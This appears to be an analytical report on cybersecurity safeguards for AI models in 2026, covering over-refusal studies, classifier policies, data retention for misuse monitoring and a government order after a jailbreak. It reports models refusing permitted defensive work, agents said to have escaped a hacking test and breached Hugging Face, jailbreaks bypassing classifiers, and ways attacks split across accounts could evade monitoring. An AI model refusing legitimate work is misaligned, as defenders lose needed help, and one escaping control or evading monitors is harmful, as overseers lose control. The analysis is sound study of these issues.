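The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 covered cybersecurity as well as biology, and in cybersecurity a refusal can come during an attack. Defenders' requests are also more likely than most users' to look dangerous. To repair a flaw, defenders first have to find it, just as an attacker would. After a break-in, they have to take apart the intruder's tools, so their questions contain a lot of malicious code.

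### Refusals at a defence competition

Most tests of over-refusal use prompts that researchers wrote for the purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students had permission to do everything they asked about, but the models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%.

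The researchers searched the prompts for 11 words common in attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Models refused 30.5% of prompts containing one of these words and 11.2% of the others. The paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent, but they appear to be different prompts rather than matched pairs, so some of the gap may come from riskier requests.

The words also account for few of the refusals. Judging by the published percentages, about 118 prompts contained one of them, and models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals were of prompts with none of the words. Campbell and colleagues trained a program to predict which prompts a model would refuse, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.572 when given just the presence or absence of an attack word or a claim of authorisation, but 0.827 when given a numerical summary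 of the prompt's whole meaning. The models seem to have refused requests whose meaning resembled an attack, so avoiding a few words would not have helped most of the students.

Refusals were most common in some of the tasks defenders need most. Models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into. They refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to incidents, but none about analysing logs. The paper sorted prompts into these categories by keyword and doesn't report how many each contained, so the exact order is uncertain.

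The method of counting refusals adds to the uncertainty. Software marked a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "I'm unable to" but also "potentially malicious". A helpful explanation of malware could easily contain the second phrase. When three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the software had counted 50%.

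Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but their data don't quite support this for the overall rate. Their figures imply that about 35 of the 100 responses the software flagged were not refusals, and that it missed about 5 refusals among the other 100. In the full set, unflagged responses outnumber flagged ones by seven to one. If the software made mistakes at the same rates there, the two kinds of error would roughly cancel out and the overall rate would stay near 12%. The differences between groups would shrink, though. Prompts with attack words would be about twice as likely to be refused as other prompts, not 2.7 times.

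The study also covers only single questions to models from 2024. A student who was refused could reword the question, and the study doesn't follow what happened next. It is good evidence that these models often refused people who were plainly defending a system, but a poor guide to how often current models do.

### Claims of permission

Students who told the model they were authorised got more refusals. When a prompt contained a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise) or the name of the competition, models refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other prompts. The rate reached 50% when a prompt contained both a claim of authorisation and an attack word, but this figure is less reliable because it appears to come from about ten prompts, judging by the other percentages.

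Campbell and colleagues rewrote prompts to remove claims of authorisation and test whether those claims caused refusals. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one case, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train competitors. Llama refused when the student mentioned a competition try-out but complied when the rewritten prompt mentioned a "challenge". However, the paper describes rewriting the prompts that models had refused. If the researchers didn't also retest the prompts that models had answered, the rate could only fall, and models sometimes answer on a second attempt anyway. The test therefore suggests that claims of authorisation make refusals more likely, but the effect is probably smaller than the measured drop.

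Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. A justification may signal that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that people attempting jailbreaks often pretend to be security researchers. Learning this would be sensible, since attackers can make the same claim as defenders. Anthropic reports, as a weakness, that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

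But defenders who honestly explain their role shouldn't be refused more often than those who say nothing. If a claim is worthless as evidence, the model should ignore it. This matters more for automated agents, because their standing instructions often describe their role. An organisation's agent for investigating break-ins might be refused more often because its instructions say it has permission to investigate them. Campbell and colleagues also worry that such an agent could fail silently and leave a system exposed, although they didn't test agents.

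### Judging a request by its content

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose that models ignore users' stated purpose when deciding whether to refuse a request. Most of the team worked at Irregular, the security firm that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. They found that three leading models refused a request when it had one introduction but carried out the same request when it had a different one. Their framework rates a request's technical content on five properties, which security experts chose by repeatedly looking for pairs of similar prompts that deserved different answers.

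Suppose a company learns of a newly published flaw in its web server software. A member of its security team asks a model for a proof of concept, a short program that exploits the flaw to show it is real. She wants to check whether the company's server is vulnerable and, later, whether the fix worked. The table rates her request on the five properties. The ratings are illustrative because Linder and colleagues don't discuss this case.

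| Property | What it measures | Rating for the proof of concept |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Meaningful: it does the main technical work, but an attacker still has to find targets and use the access |
| Offensive risk | The harm to expect if the user is an attacker | Medium: a break-in could expose data and disrupt a business |
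| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer demonstrates | Several years' experience, or much less if a working exploit is already public |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Moderate: it deals with one specific flaw |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Occasional |

The framework doesn't include rules for acting on these ratings, because that depends on how much risk a developer will accept. The strictest policy that Linder and colleagues sketch allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate, which would rule out the proof of concept. A policy that also included complexity as a factor could allow it once a working exploit was public, since the answer would then give attackers little they couldn't find with a web search.

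The ratings also suggest a compromise. The model could write a program that detects whether the server is vulnerable but doesn't take control of it. This would give the defender most of what she needs and leave an attacker with most of the work still to do. If she only asked the model to scan her company's code for common flaws, it would contribute very little to an attack. If she asked it to find other vulnerable servers on the internet and run the program against them, it would be carrying out nearly the whole attack. A classifier that blocked the whole subject would treat all these requests the same way.

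Putting the framework into practice would be difficult. Linder and colleagues relied on experts to rate requests by hand, and a working safeguard would have to rate them automatically. The experts sometimes disagreed, especially about how often legitimate users make a given request, an estimate that depends on where each expert has worked. An attacker can also split an attack into small requests that each look harmless, so a developer would still need to monitor accounts over time.

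The framework also leaves out how often attackers make a given request, as Linder and colleagues acknowledge. A request that is rare among defenders may be even rarer among attackers. A developer would need to know how often each group makes the request to estimate how likely it is that a user means harm.

### From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.1

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, many users complained about its safeguards. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register, counted more than 30 reports that month from Claude Code users that the safeguards had flagged seemingly harmless content, including teaching material for a cybersecurity course and ordinary programming. Some users also found that Claude didn't recognise exemptions Anthropic had already granted for their security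 work when they used it through the API.

Thirty reports are few for such a widely used product, but Cursor, a code editor that resells access to Claude, noticed the problem too. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply on Cursor's behalf said that the new model's filters were noticeably stricter than those on Opus 4.6 and were producing many false positives on legitimate code. It advised the customer to switch models.

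Fable 5 was stricter still when it came out in June, and Anthropic added further safeguards that month before bringing the model back after a government order. Anthropic then published the rules its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to follow. They sort requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, offer attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual-use work includes developing exploits and penetration testing. Anthropic blocks it for the general public until it has better ways to identify legitimate users.
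- Low-risk dual-use work includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic wants to allow much of this but said its safety margin still blocked a large fraction.
- Benign uses include fixing known flaws, responding to incidents and taking malware apart to see how it works. The classifiers aren't intended to block these.

The proof of concept is an exploit, so it would fall into the high-risk category. The rules therefore block it for everyone, including the security worker employed by the web server's owner, even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

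In September, Anthropic said that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives than before. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes the company as saying this was partly because people could now use the model to discover vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic didn't say how much of the improvement came from this looser policy.

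Better detection spares harmless users without helping attackers, whereas a looser policy also lets some attackers through. Suppose Fable 5 wrongly stopped 100 sessions, including 40 in which somebody was looking for flaws in source code (the numbers are invented). Allowing that work would prevent all 40 of those wrongful stops. Better detection would then have to prevent only 20 of the remaining 60, or a third, to reach a 60% reduction overall.

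Some separate evidence points to better detection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a test on security-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that a language model had identified as purely defensive. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, though still more than Opus 5's. Anthropic had always intended to allow this kind of work, so a change in what it permits can't be the whole explanation. But the company partly credits the revised policy for this result too. That is plausible, because when a classifier no longer has to block the search for flaws, harmless tasks that resemble that search are less similar to what it must block.

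Anthropic also found that the new classifiers caught every harmful example in its own coverage test. This suggests that it didn't reduce false positives simply by letting more attacks through, although we can't tell from a perfect score how the classifiers would do on harder examples.

The looser policy may have helped attackers only a little. Anthropic now allows searches for flaws in source code, which it considers mostly defensive work, but still blocks them in compiled programs, where only machine-readable code is available. This distinction works less well for open-source software, because attackers can read the source too.

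A stronger reason is that Opus 5, which was already available, is about as good as Mythos 5.1 at finding flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. The two models differ much more at exploiting flaws. Given known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 98% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. So Anthropic now allows Mythos 5.1 to be used for finding flaws but still blocks its use for building exploits. This affects penetration testers most, because they need exploits for their jobs.

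Anthropic has also tried to help defenders without giving them direct access to its strongest model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool for business customers that scans their code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers can't ask it for an exploit. The tool would suit a software company with code to secure, but not a team that needs to investigate a break-in.

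### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the security training institute SANS, the agents were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced their refusals. The intrusion lasted about four days.

To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first sent the attackers' commands and malicious code to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's computers. With the model's help, the team finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would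 usually take.

Hugging Face later identified the models that had refused as Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 classify incident response and taking malware apart as benign. If Hugging Face describes its requests accurately, the blocks on Fable were false positives by Anthropic's standard.

The case quickly became an argument against safeguards in general. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former chief AI adviser, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told her that defenders in the middle of an incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code. Delangue's business depends on openly available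 models, so he has a reason to press the point, but he is right about what incident responders need. Hugging Face was more careful than Sacks in its disclosure, saying that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. A model can help an investigator read an attacker's code and still refuse to write new exploits.

It is hard to tell how much harm the refusals did. The security group Cisco Talos writes that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the length of the delay. The switch also kept the stolen passwords and attack data inside the company's systems, so Hugging Face may have been better off using a model on its own systems from the start.

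SANS now advises security teams to test a downloadable model before they need one. That would protect them from refusals, but a small hospital may not have the computers or staff to run one. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the incident, which helps only with future attacks.

### When a flaw stays open

No one appears to have published a measurement of the harm to third parties when a refusal delays a repair to software they rely on. The best-documented case of a refusal during a real attack involved Hugging Face, but according to SANS, the company found that the intruders had taken no user data. Nothing suggests that the refusals harmed its users. Campbell and colleagues say in their methods that they compared each student team's refusal rate with its competition score, which could have shown whether refusals made systems less secure, but their paper doesn't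 report the result.

A short delay for one programmer can still cause a lot of harm when thousands of others are waiting for the fix. In an invented example, 5,000 organisations use a program with a serious flaw, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of an attacker breaking in through it. Each day of delay then causes half a break-in on average, so a refusal that postponed the repair by three days would cause 1.5.

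Many refusals would not delay the repair, however. *Mythos* (2026), by the security consultancy NCC Group, argues that organisations are now limited mainly by how fast they can decide which flaws are urgent and release safe fixes, rather than by how many flaws they can detect. If a fix has to wait two weeks for testing anyway, losing an afternoon to a refusal may make no difference. But a proof of concept helps a team decide which flaws are urgent, because it shows which ones an attacker can really use and which only look dangerous. Fable 5.1 will now find flaws for anyone, which gives teams more to sort through, but it blocks the exploits that would help them do the sorting.

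## The 30-day data retention rule and its partial withdrawal

Fable 5's classifiers mainly affected people working in biology and security, but a storage rule that Anthropic introduced with the model applied to every request. From June 9, 2026, customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept 30 days' storage of everything they sent and received, even if they had contracts for zero data retention. Anthropic suspended the rule for some companies within three months, and in November began replacing it with a system that keeps the stored data under the customer's control.

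### What the rule required

Nothing changed for most users, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans and from businesses without a zero-retention contract. A business with such a contract could keep it for older models, but had to turn on storage in part of its account before using Fable 5 there.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It can keep flagged text for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The company also said it would not train its models on the data.

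Anthropic introduced the rule to catch attacks spread over many requests, such as trying hundreds of versions of one prompt. If each version has a 0.5% chance of getting past the classifier (an invented figure), an attacker who tries 500 has a 92% chance that at least one works. Each blocked attempt, viewed alone, looks like the false positives that ordinary users routinely trigger.

Other attacks may never trigger a block. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question is ordinary, and the combination is more suspicious, although a penetration tester might well ask both.

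Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes another case, misuse by people who had stolen business customers' credentials. If a thief uses a bank's login, each request may look like the bank's normal work, and only a change in the overall pattern of requests reveals the theft.

These are good reasons to store requests for a while, but they don't justify 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic never argued for that number. It may be too short for biology. If someone spent three months developing a weapon, a 30-day store would hold only about a third of their requests, unless an early one had been flagged.

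The rule also left a gap because Anthropic's list of covered models doesn't include any Opus model. Customers with zero data retention could keep using Opus without having their data stored. Opus 5 finds software flaws about as well as Mythos 5.1, so an attacker who only wanted to find flaws would have lost little by avoiding the monitored models, though the rule mattered more for exploit development.

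### The parts of the privacy cost

Storing conversations can harm users in several different ways, and Anthropic's protections deal with some of them better than others.

These protections work best against casual reading by staff, because few people have access and the log records what they open. Those people see a conversation mainly when software flags it as unsafe, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the criteria its software uses. False positives mostly affect specialists, so a reviewer is more likely to read a virologist's unpublished results than her colleague's travel plans.

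The second danger is a breach. Only data that is still stored can be stolen, so the length of storage matters as well as its security. Other companies that handle AI traffic have had leaks. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI providers, dropped three of them after researchers found that some prompts had been exposed or sent to undisclosed third parties. OpenRouter also removed 125 connections from its zero-retention list. A promise of zero retention evidently depends on every company that handles the request.

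Courts can also demand stored text. In 2025, a court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data. The order is the clearest evidence that deleting text after 30 days protects users less than never storing it, because a court can require a company to keep the text for years.

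European companies also worried about American law. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) cites Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, who raised the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad. Many of these European companies already used Amazon's cloud, which is also American, but the rule added a month of stored text that the authorities could demand.

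Some customers would break their own obligations by letting Anthropic store the text, even if nobody read it. An American hospital needs a contract called a business associate agreement with any outside firm that handles its patients' records, and it might have one with Amazon but not with Anthropic. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see inside information, privileged legal material and reports of side effects. Adding another company that holds such data takes staff time, because the customer has to notify clients, amend contracts and review the legal basis for each use before sending any requests.

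The last drawback is self-censorship, where people stop asking legitimate questions because somebody might be watching. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by roughly a fifth or more after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the scale of internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so many of the lost views were presumably harmless.

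The comparison with AI models is loose. Wikipedia's readers had reason to fear a government, whereas Anthropic's business customers mostly risked having the company suspend their accounts. Many of their employees probably didn't know which setting applied. But people in Penney's study avoided the kinds of subjects that misuse monitoring looks for. A virologist who knows that questions about pathogens attract reviewers has a similar reason to hold back, and any questions she doesn't ask won't be counted as false positives.

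### Firms that stayed away

In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called it essential for catching attacks that span many requests. Anthropic later acknowledged that many companies, particularly in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. Help Net Security wrote that firms that accepted the security argument still could not use the models.

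These firms could still use Opus 4.8, so their loss was the difference between it and Fable 5, the better model. The same was true for biologists whose requests Fable 5 passed on to Opus 4.8. But the firms lost Fable 5 for all their work, including work that biology classifiers would never have interfered with. A bank, for example, might have wanted it only to tidy up old code.

The rule also affected people outside these firms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because storing its private questions would have exposed them. People who relied on those tests to compare models therefore had no verified result for Fable 5.

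Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an additional complaint. AWS sells access to models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. Before Fable 5, Bedrock did not share customers' requests with those developers, which is why many security departments had approved it. InfoQ reports that customers had to let their data leave AWS and go to Anthropic to use Fable 5, and that the setting to allow this went live with the model, without advance notice to security teams. AWS recorded changes to the setting under a different label from Bedrock's usual activity, so a company's monitoring tools could miss them.

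AWS has since dropped that arrangement. Its page *Data retention* says that stored text now stays within AWS and isn't shared with Anthropic, but that AWS employees may review the text from any request to Fable 5. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* instead limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. A lawyer deciding whether privileged documents can go through the service would want to know which is right.

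Microsoft was the most prominent company reported to have limited its use of Fable 5 because of the rule. On June 10, Reuters, citing a Verge report based on unnamed sources, wrote that Microsoft was limiting employees' use of the model while its lawyers evaluated the rule, out of concern for customer data and confidential information. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* calls this a temporary ban in the headline, but the text says only that Microsoft was "reportedly limiting" use. The report is plausible, given how many other firms had the same difficulty, but it doesn't establish that Microsoft told all staff to stop using the model for work. Any restriction had little effect at first, because Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within days to comply with an unrelated US government order.

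### How the replacement works

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. The system still stores requests and answers for 30 days, but on infrastructure that the customer controls. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers a request as usual, with the real-time classifiers still running. The request and answer then go to the customer's own cloud storage, and the temporary copies are deleted. The customer holds the encryption keys and decides who has access.
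2. Monitoring software scans the stored text for patterns across many exchanges, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or signs of a stolen login. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes these as occasional 15-minute scans by Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs.
3. If the software finds something, it creates a Safety Case. This gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifying numbers of the suspicious conversations, but none of their text. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't open the conversations.
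4. The customer's security team reads the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic. On Anthropic's own platform it has seven days to respond.

The design removes most of the obstacles that kept regulated firms away. A bank doesn't have to add Anthropic to the companies that store its clients' data, and its own employees, whom it has already trained and cleared, read the flagged conversations.

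Other privacy problems remain or move to the customer. A company that previously stored nothing now holds a month of its staff's conversations with an AI model, which thieves could steal or an opponent in a lawsuit could request. It is also unsettled whether someone suing Anthropic could obtain logs on a customer's servers. Self-censorship could even increase, because an employee who asks a clumsy question may mind her employer's security department reading it more than a stranger at Anthropic.

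The customer also has to trust the monitoring software, which must decrypt the text to scan it. Even if Anthropic promises that its staff can't see the conversations, its systems still can. When the two companies previewed their plans in August, neither had published an independent audit of its design.

### Who pays for storage and review

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer's cloud provider charges for storing, reading, writing and moving the data. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the storage fees would be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage.

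A rough calculation supports him. The average exchange in Anthropic's 2025 sample contained about 20,000 tokens, or around 80 kilobytes of text. Under the 30-day rule, a large company with a million such exchanges a day would be storing about 2,400 gigabytes at any time. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, that costs about $50 a month, excluding charges for reading and writing the data.

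Review could cost much more, because people have to do it. If the software flagged one exchange in 10,000 (an invented rate) and each took 15 minutes to check, the same company would have 25 hours of work a day, enough for three full-time employees. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers did this work. Somebody else now bears the expense, so it no longer appears in the developer's accounts, and neither does the afternoon that a blocked user loses.

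There is a good argument for moving it, though. A bank's security team knows which employees are running an authorised penetration test, so it can dismiss in minutes a false positive that an outsider might never resolve. Large banks already monitor staff for misconduct, and some wanted help extending this to AI agents. But a small company without a security department gets the same alerts and has nobody to read them.

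### What the new system may miss

Anthropic originally justified storage by the need to compare requests over time and across accounts. The new system still allows comparison over time within each customer's logs, but it probably weakens comparison between customers.

Suppose the software flags any customer whose logs contain 100 near-identical jailbreak attempts. An attacker with stolen logins from ten companies sends 50 attempts through each. If one developer held all the logs, its software could find all 500. Because each customer's logs are scanned separately, each scan finds only 50 and triggers no alert. Anthropic receives an alert whenever a customer's logs reach the threshold, so it could notice ten similar alerts in one week, but this attack produces none. Anthropic hasn't explained whether its software can combine weaker signals from different customers without moving the text.

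This matters because serious attackers divide up their work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen passwords between sessions. Whether the new system would catch a similar operation depends on how many customers' accounts the attackers use.

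Slow responses are another weakness. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were inside its systems for about four days, so a customer that took the full week to respond could be reporting on an attack that had already ended. The system also relies on the customer's honesty, which is reasonable when an outsider has stolen a bank's login but less so when the culprit works in the team that reviews the flags.

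Anthropic may also learn less about its own mistakes, because it can't use the stored text to train its classifiers and depends on customers to tell it which flags were wrong. Customers know what their employees were doing, so careful reports could give Anthropic better information than it had before. But if customers dismiss cases in bulk to clear the queue, false positives will continue and Anthropic won't be able to check those cases.

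### Has the rollout happened?

Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers on November 23 as a public beta, an early version for general testing. It works with Anthropic's own platform and with the Amazon and Google clouds, but not yet with Microsoft's. Abdullahi lists several kinds of data that the beta leaves out, including uploaded files, the results of requests processed in bulk, and sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. The beta also excludes workspaces set up for health records under HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, so hospitals that use them can't benefit yet.

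In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use the Fable models with no data storage. On AWS, this exemption ends on December 31, 2026. After that, AWS will store all of these customers' Fable traffic for up to 30 days.

The exemption fits poorly with Anthropic's claim in August that storage was essential. Less than a month later, the company waived the storage requirement for some of its largest customers for about four months, leaving only the real-time classifiers and its other enforcement systems. Anthropic may have reasoned that a well-known bank is unlikely to build a weapon. But the risk of stolen business logins was one of its own reasons for storing requests, and a large bank's login would be especially useful to a thief. Either Anthropic thought it could tolerate the extra risk for a few months, or it gave more weight to pressure from customers than to the risk.

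Commercial pressure was strong. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and that the change came as the company prepared to go public. OpenAI had also just announced that it would not impose a similar rule.

### OpenAI's equivalent

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Like Anthropic's, it scans related exchanges for patterns while the text stays on storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the suspected misuse. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can share the relevant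 text in an appeal. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's ordinary practices differed less than Axios suggested. OpenAI also stores business customers' requests for up to 30 days by default, and a customer needs its approval for zero retention. The main difference was that Anthropic withdrew zero retention for its strongest models from every customer that had it, while OpenAI continued to offer it.

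By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed zero retention with Private Safety Processing among its options and referred to a technical white paper. OpenAI also reserved the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers after notifying them in writing. In most such cases, OpenAI would encrypt the stored text and exclude it from human review. But its staff could read whatever the classifiers flagged if OpenAI considered this necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

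This preserves most customers' privacy and reduces it only for the few whom OpenAI has some reason to suspect. It would miss patterns from customers whom nobody suspects yet, though the automated scans are supposed to catch those. If the customer is itself the attacker, it will also learn from the written notice when to leave.

AWS stores only traffic that a classifier has flagged for most OpenAI models, but it stores all traffic for the Fable models. Storing only flagged traffic protects the privacy of almost all users, but it discards the exchanges that look harmless on their own, which Anthropic wanted to compare.

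### Who got relief

The companies that shaped the replacement were large. Anthropic says its discussions covered a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic heard from a self-selected group of big buyers and did not survey the market. Smaller companies can apply, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that applying doesn't guarantee access. The temporary exemption covers customers' own internal applications. A start-up that builds a product on Fable 5 for other businesses can extend the exemption to them only under terms agreed with Anthropic.

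The change did not help individual subscribers. Anthropic stored their conversations before June 9 and still does, and OpenAI's zero-retention options don't cover its consumer plans either. An independent virologist with a personal subscription has the same questions as one at a drug company, but the developer stores her conversations, and its approved reviewers may read them if a classifier flags her work.

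## The June 2026 order against foreign users of two models

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell in real time which of its users were American, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

The dispute was over whether Fable 5's safeguards still kept the public from using the underlying model's hacking ability. Nobody disputed that this ability was dangerous, but the government acted on thin evidence that the safeguards no longer blocked access to it.

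### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on June 9. Officials did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

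According to Anthropic's side, the government phoned the company at about 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not meet the deadline. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

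Lutnick's letter required a government licence before any foreign national could use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it, so the order covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as a user in Beijing. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an expert who said the department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use these models remotely and the export rules don't control remote access.

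On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### What Amazon had found

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code demonstrating the exploit.

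Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others reached it too. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and that the model gave the kind of help defenders need every day. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Amazon's own tests found the same behaviour in every leading model the company tried, including its own.

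These comparisons make the report poor evidence that Fable 5 had given the public a dangerous new capability. They don't prove that the jailbreak was harmless, because tests on easy flaws can't show what a stronger model would do with hard ones. That would require trying the same bypass on flaws that only Mythos 5 could find or exploit. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

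More worrying evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute, where Xander Davies announced on June 9 that his team had, within hours, made a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps as an agent. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* quotes him as calling this "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful tasks. It is unclear whether American officials took his finding into account.

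### The government's side

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, said on June 13 that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the Fable 5 jailbreak or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is plainly serious, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained no details, only the demand to take Fable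 5 down.

Both accounts may be partly true. Anthropic kept the models online after the call and argued that the jailbreak was minor, which officials could have taken as a refusal. But no developer could train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes.

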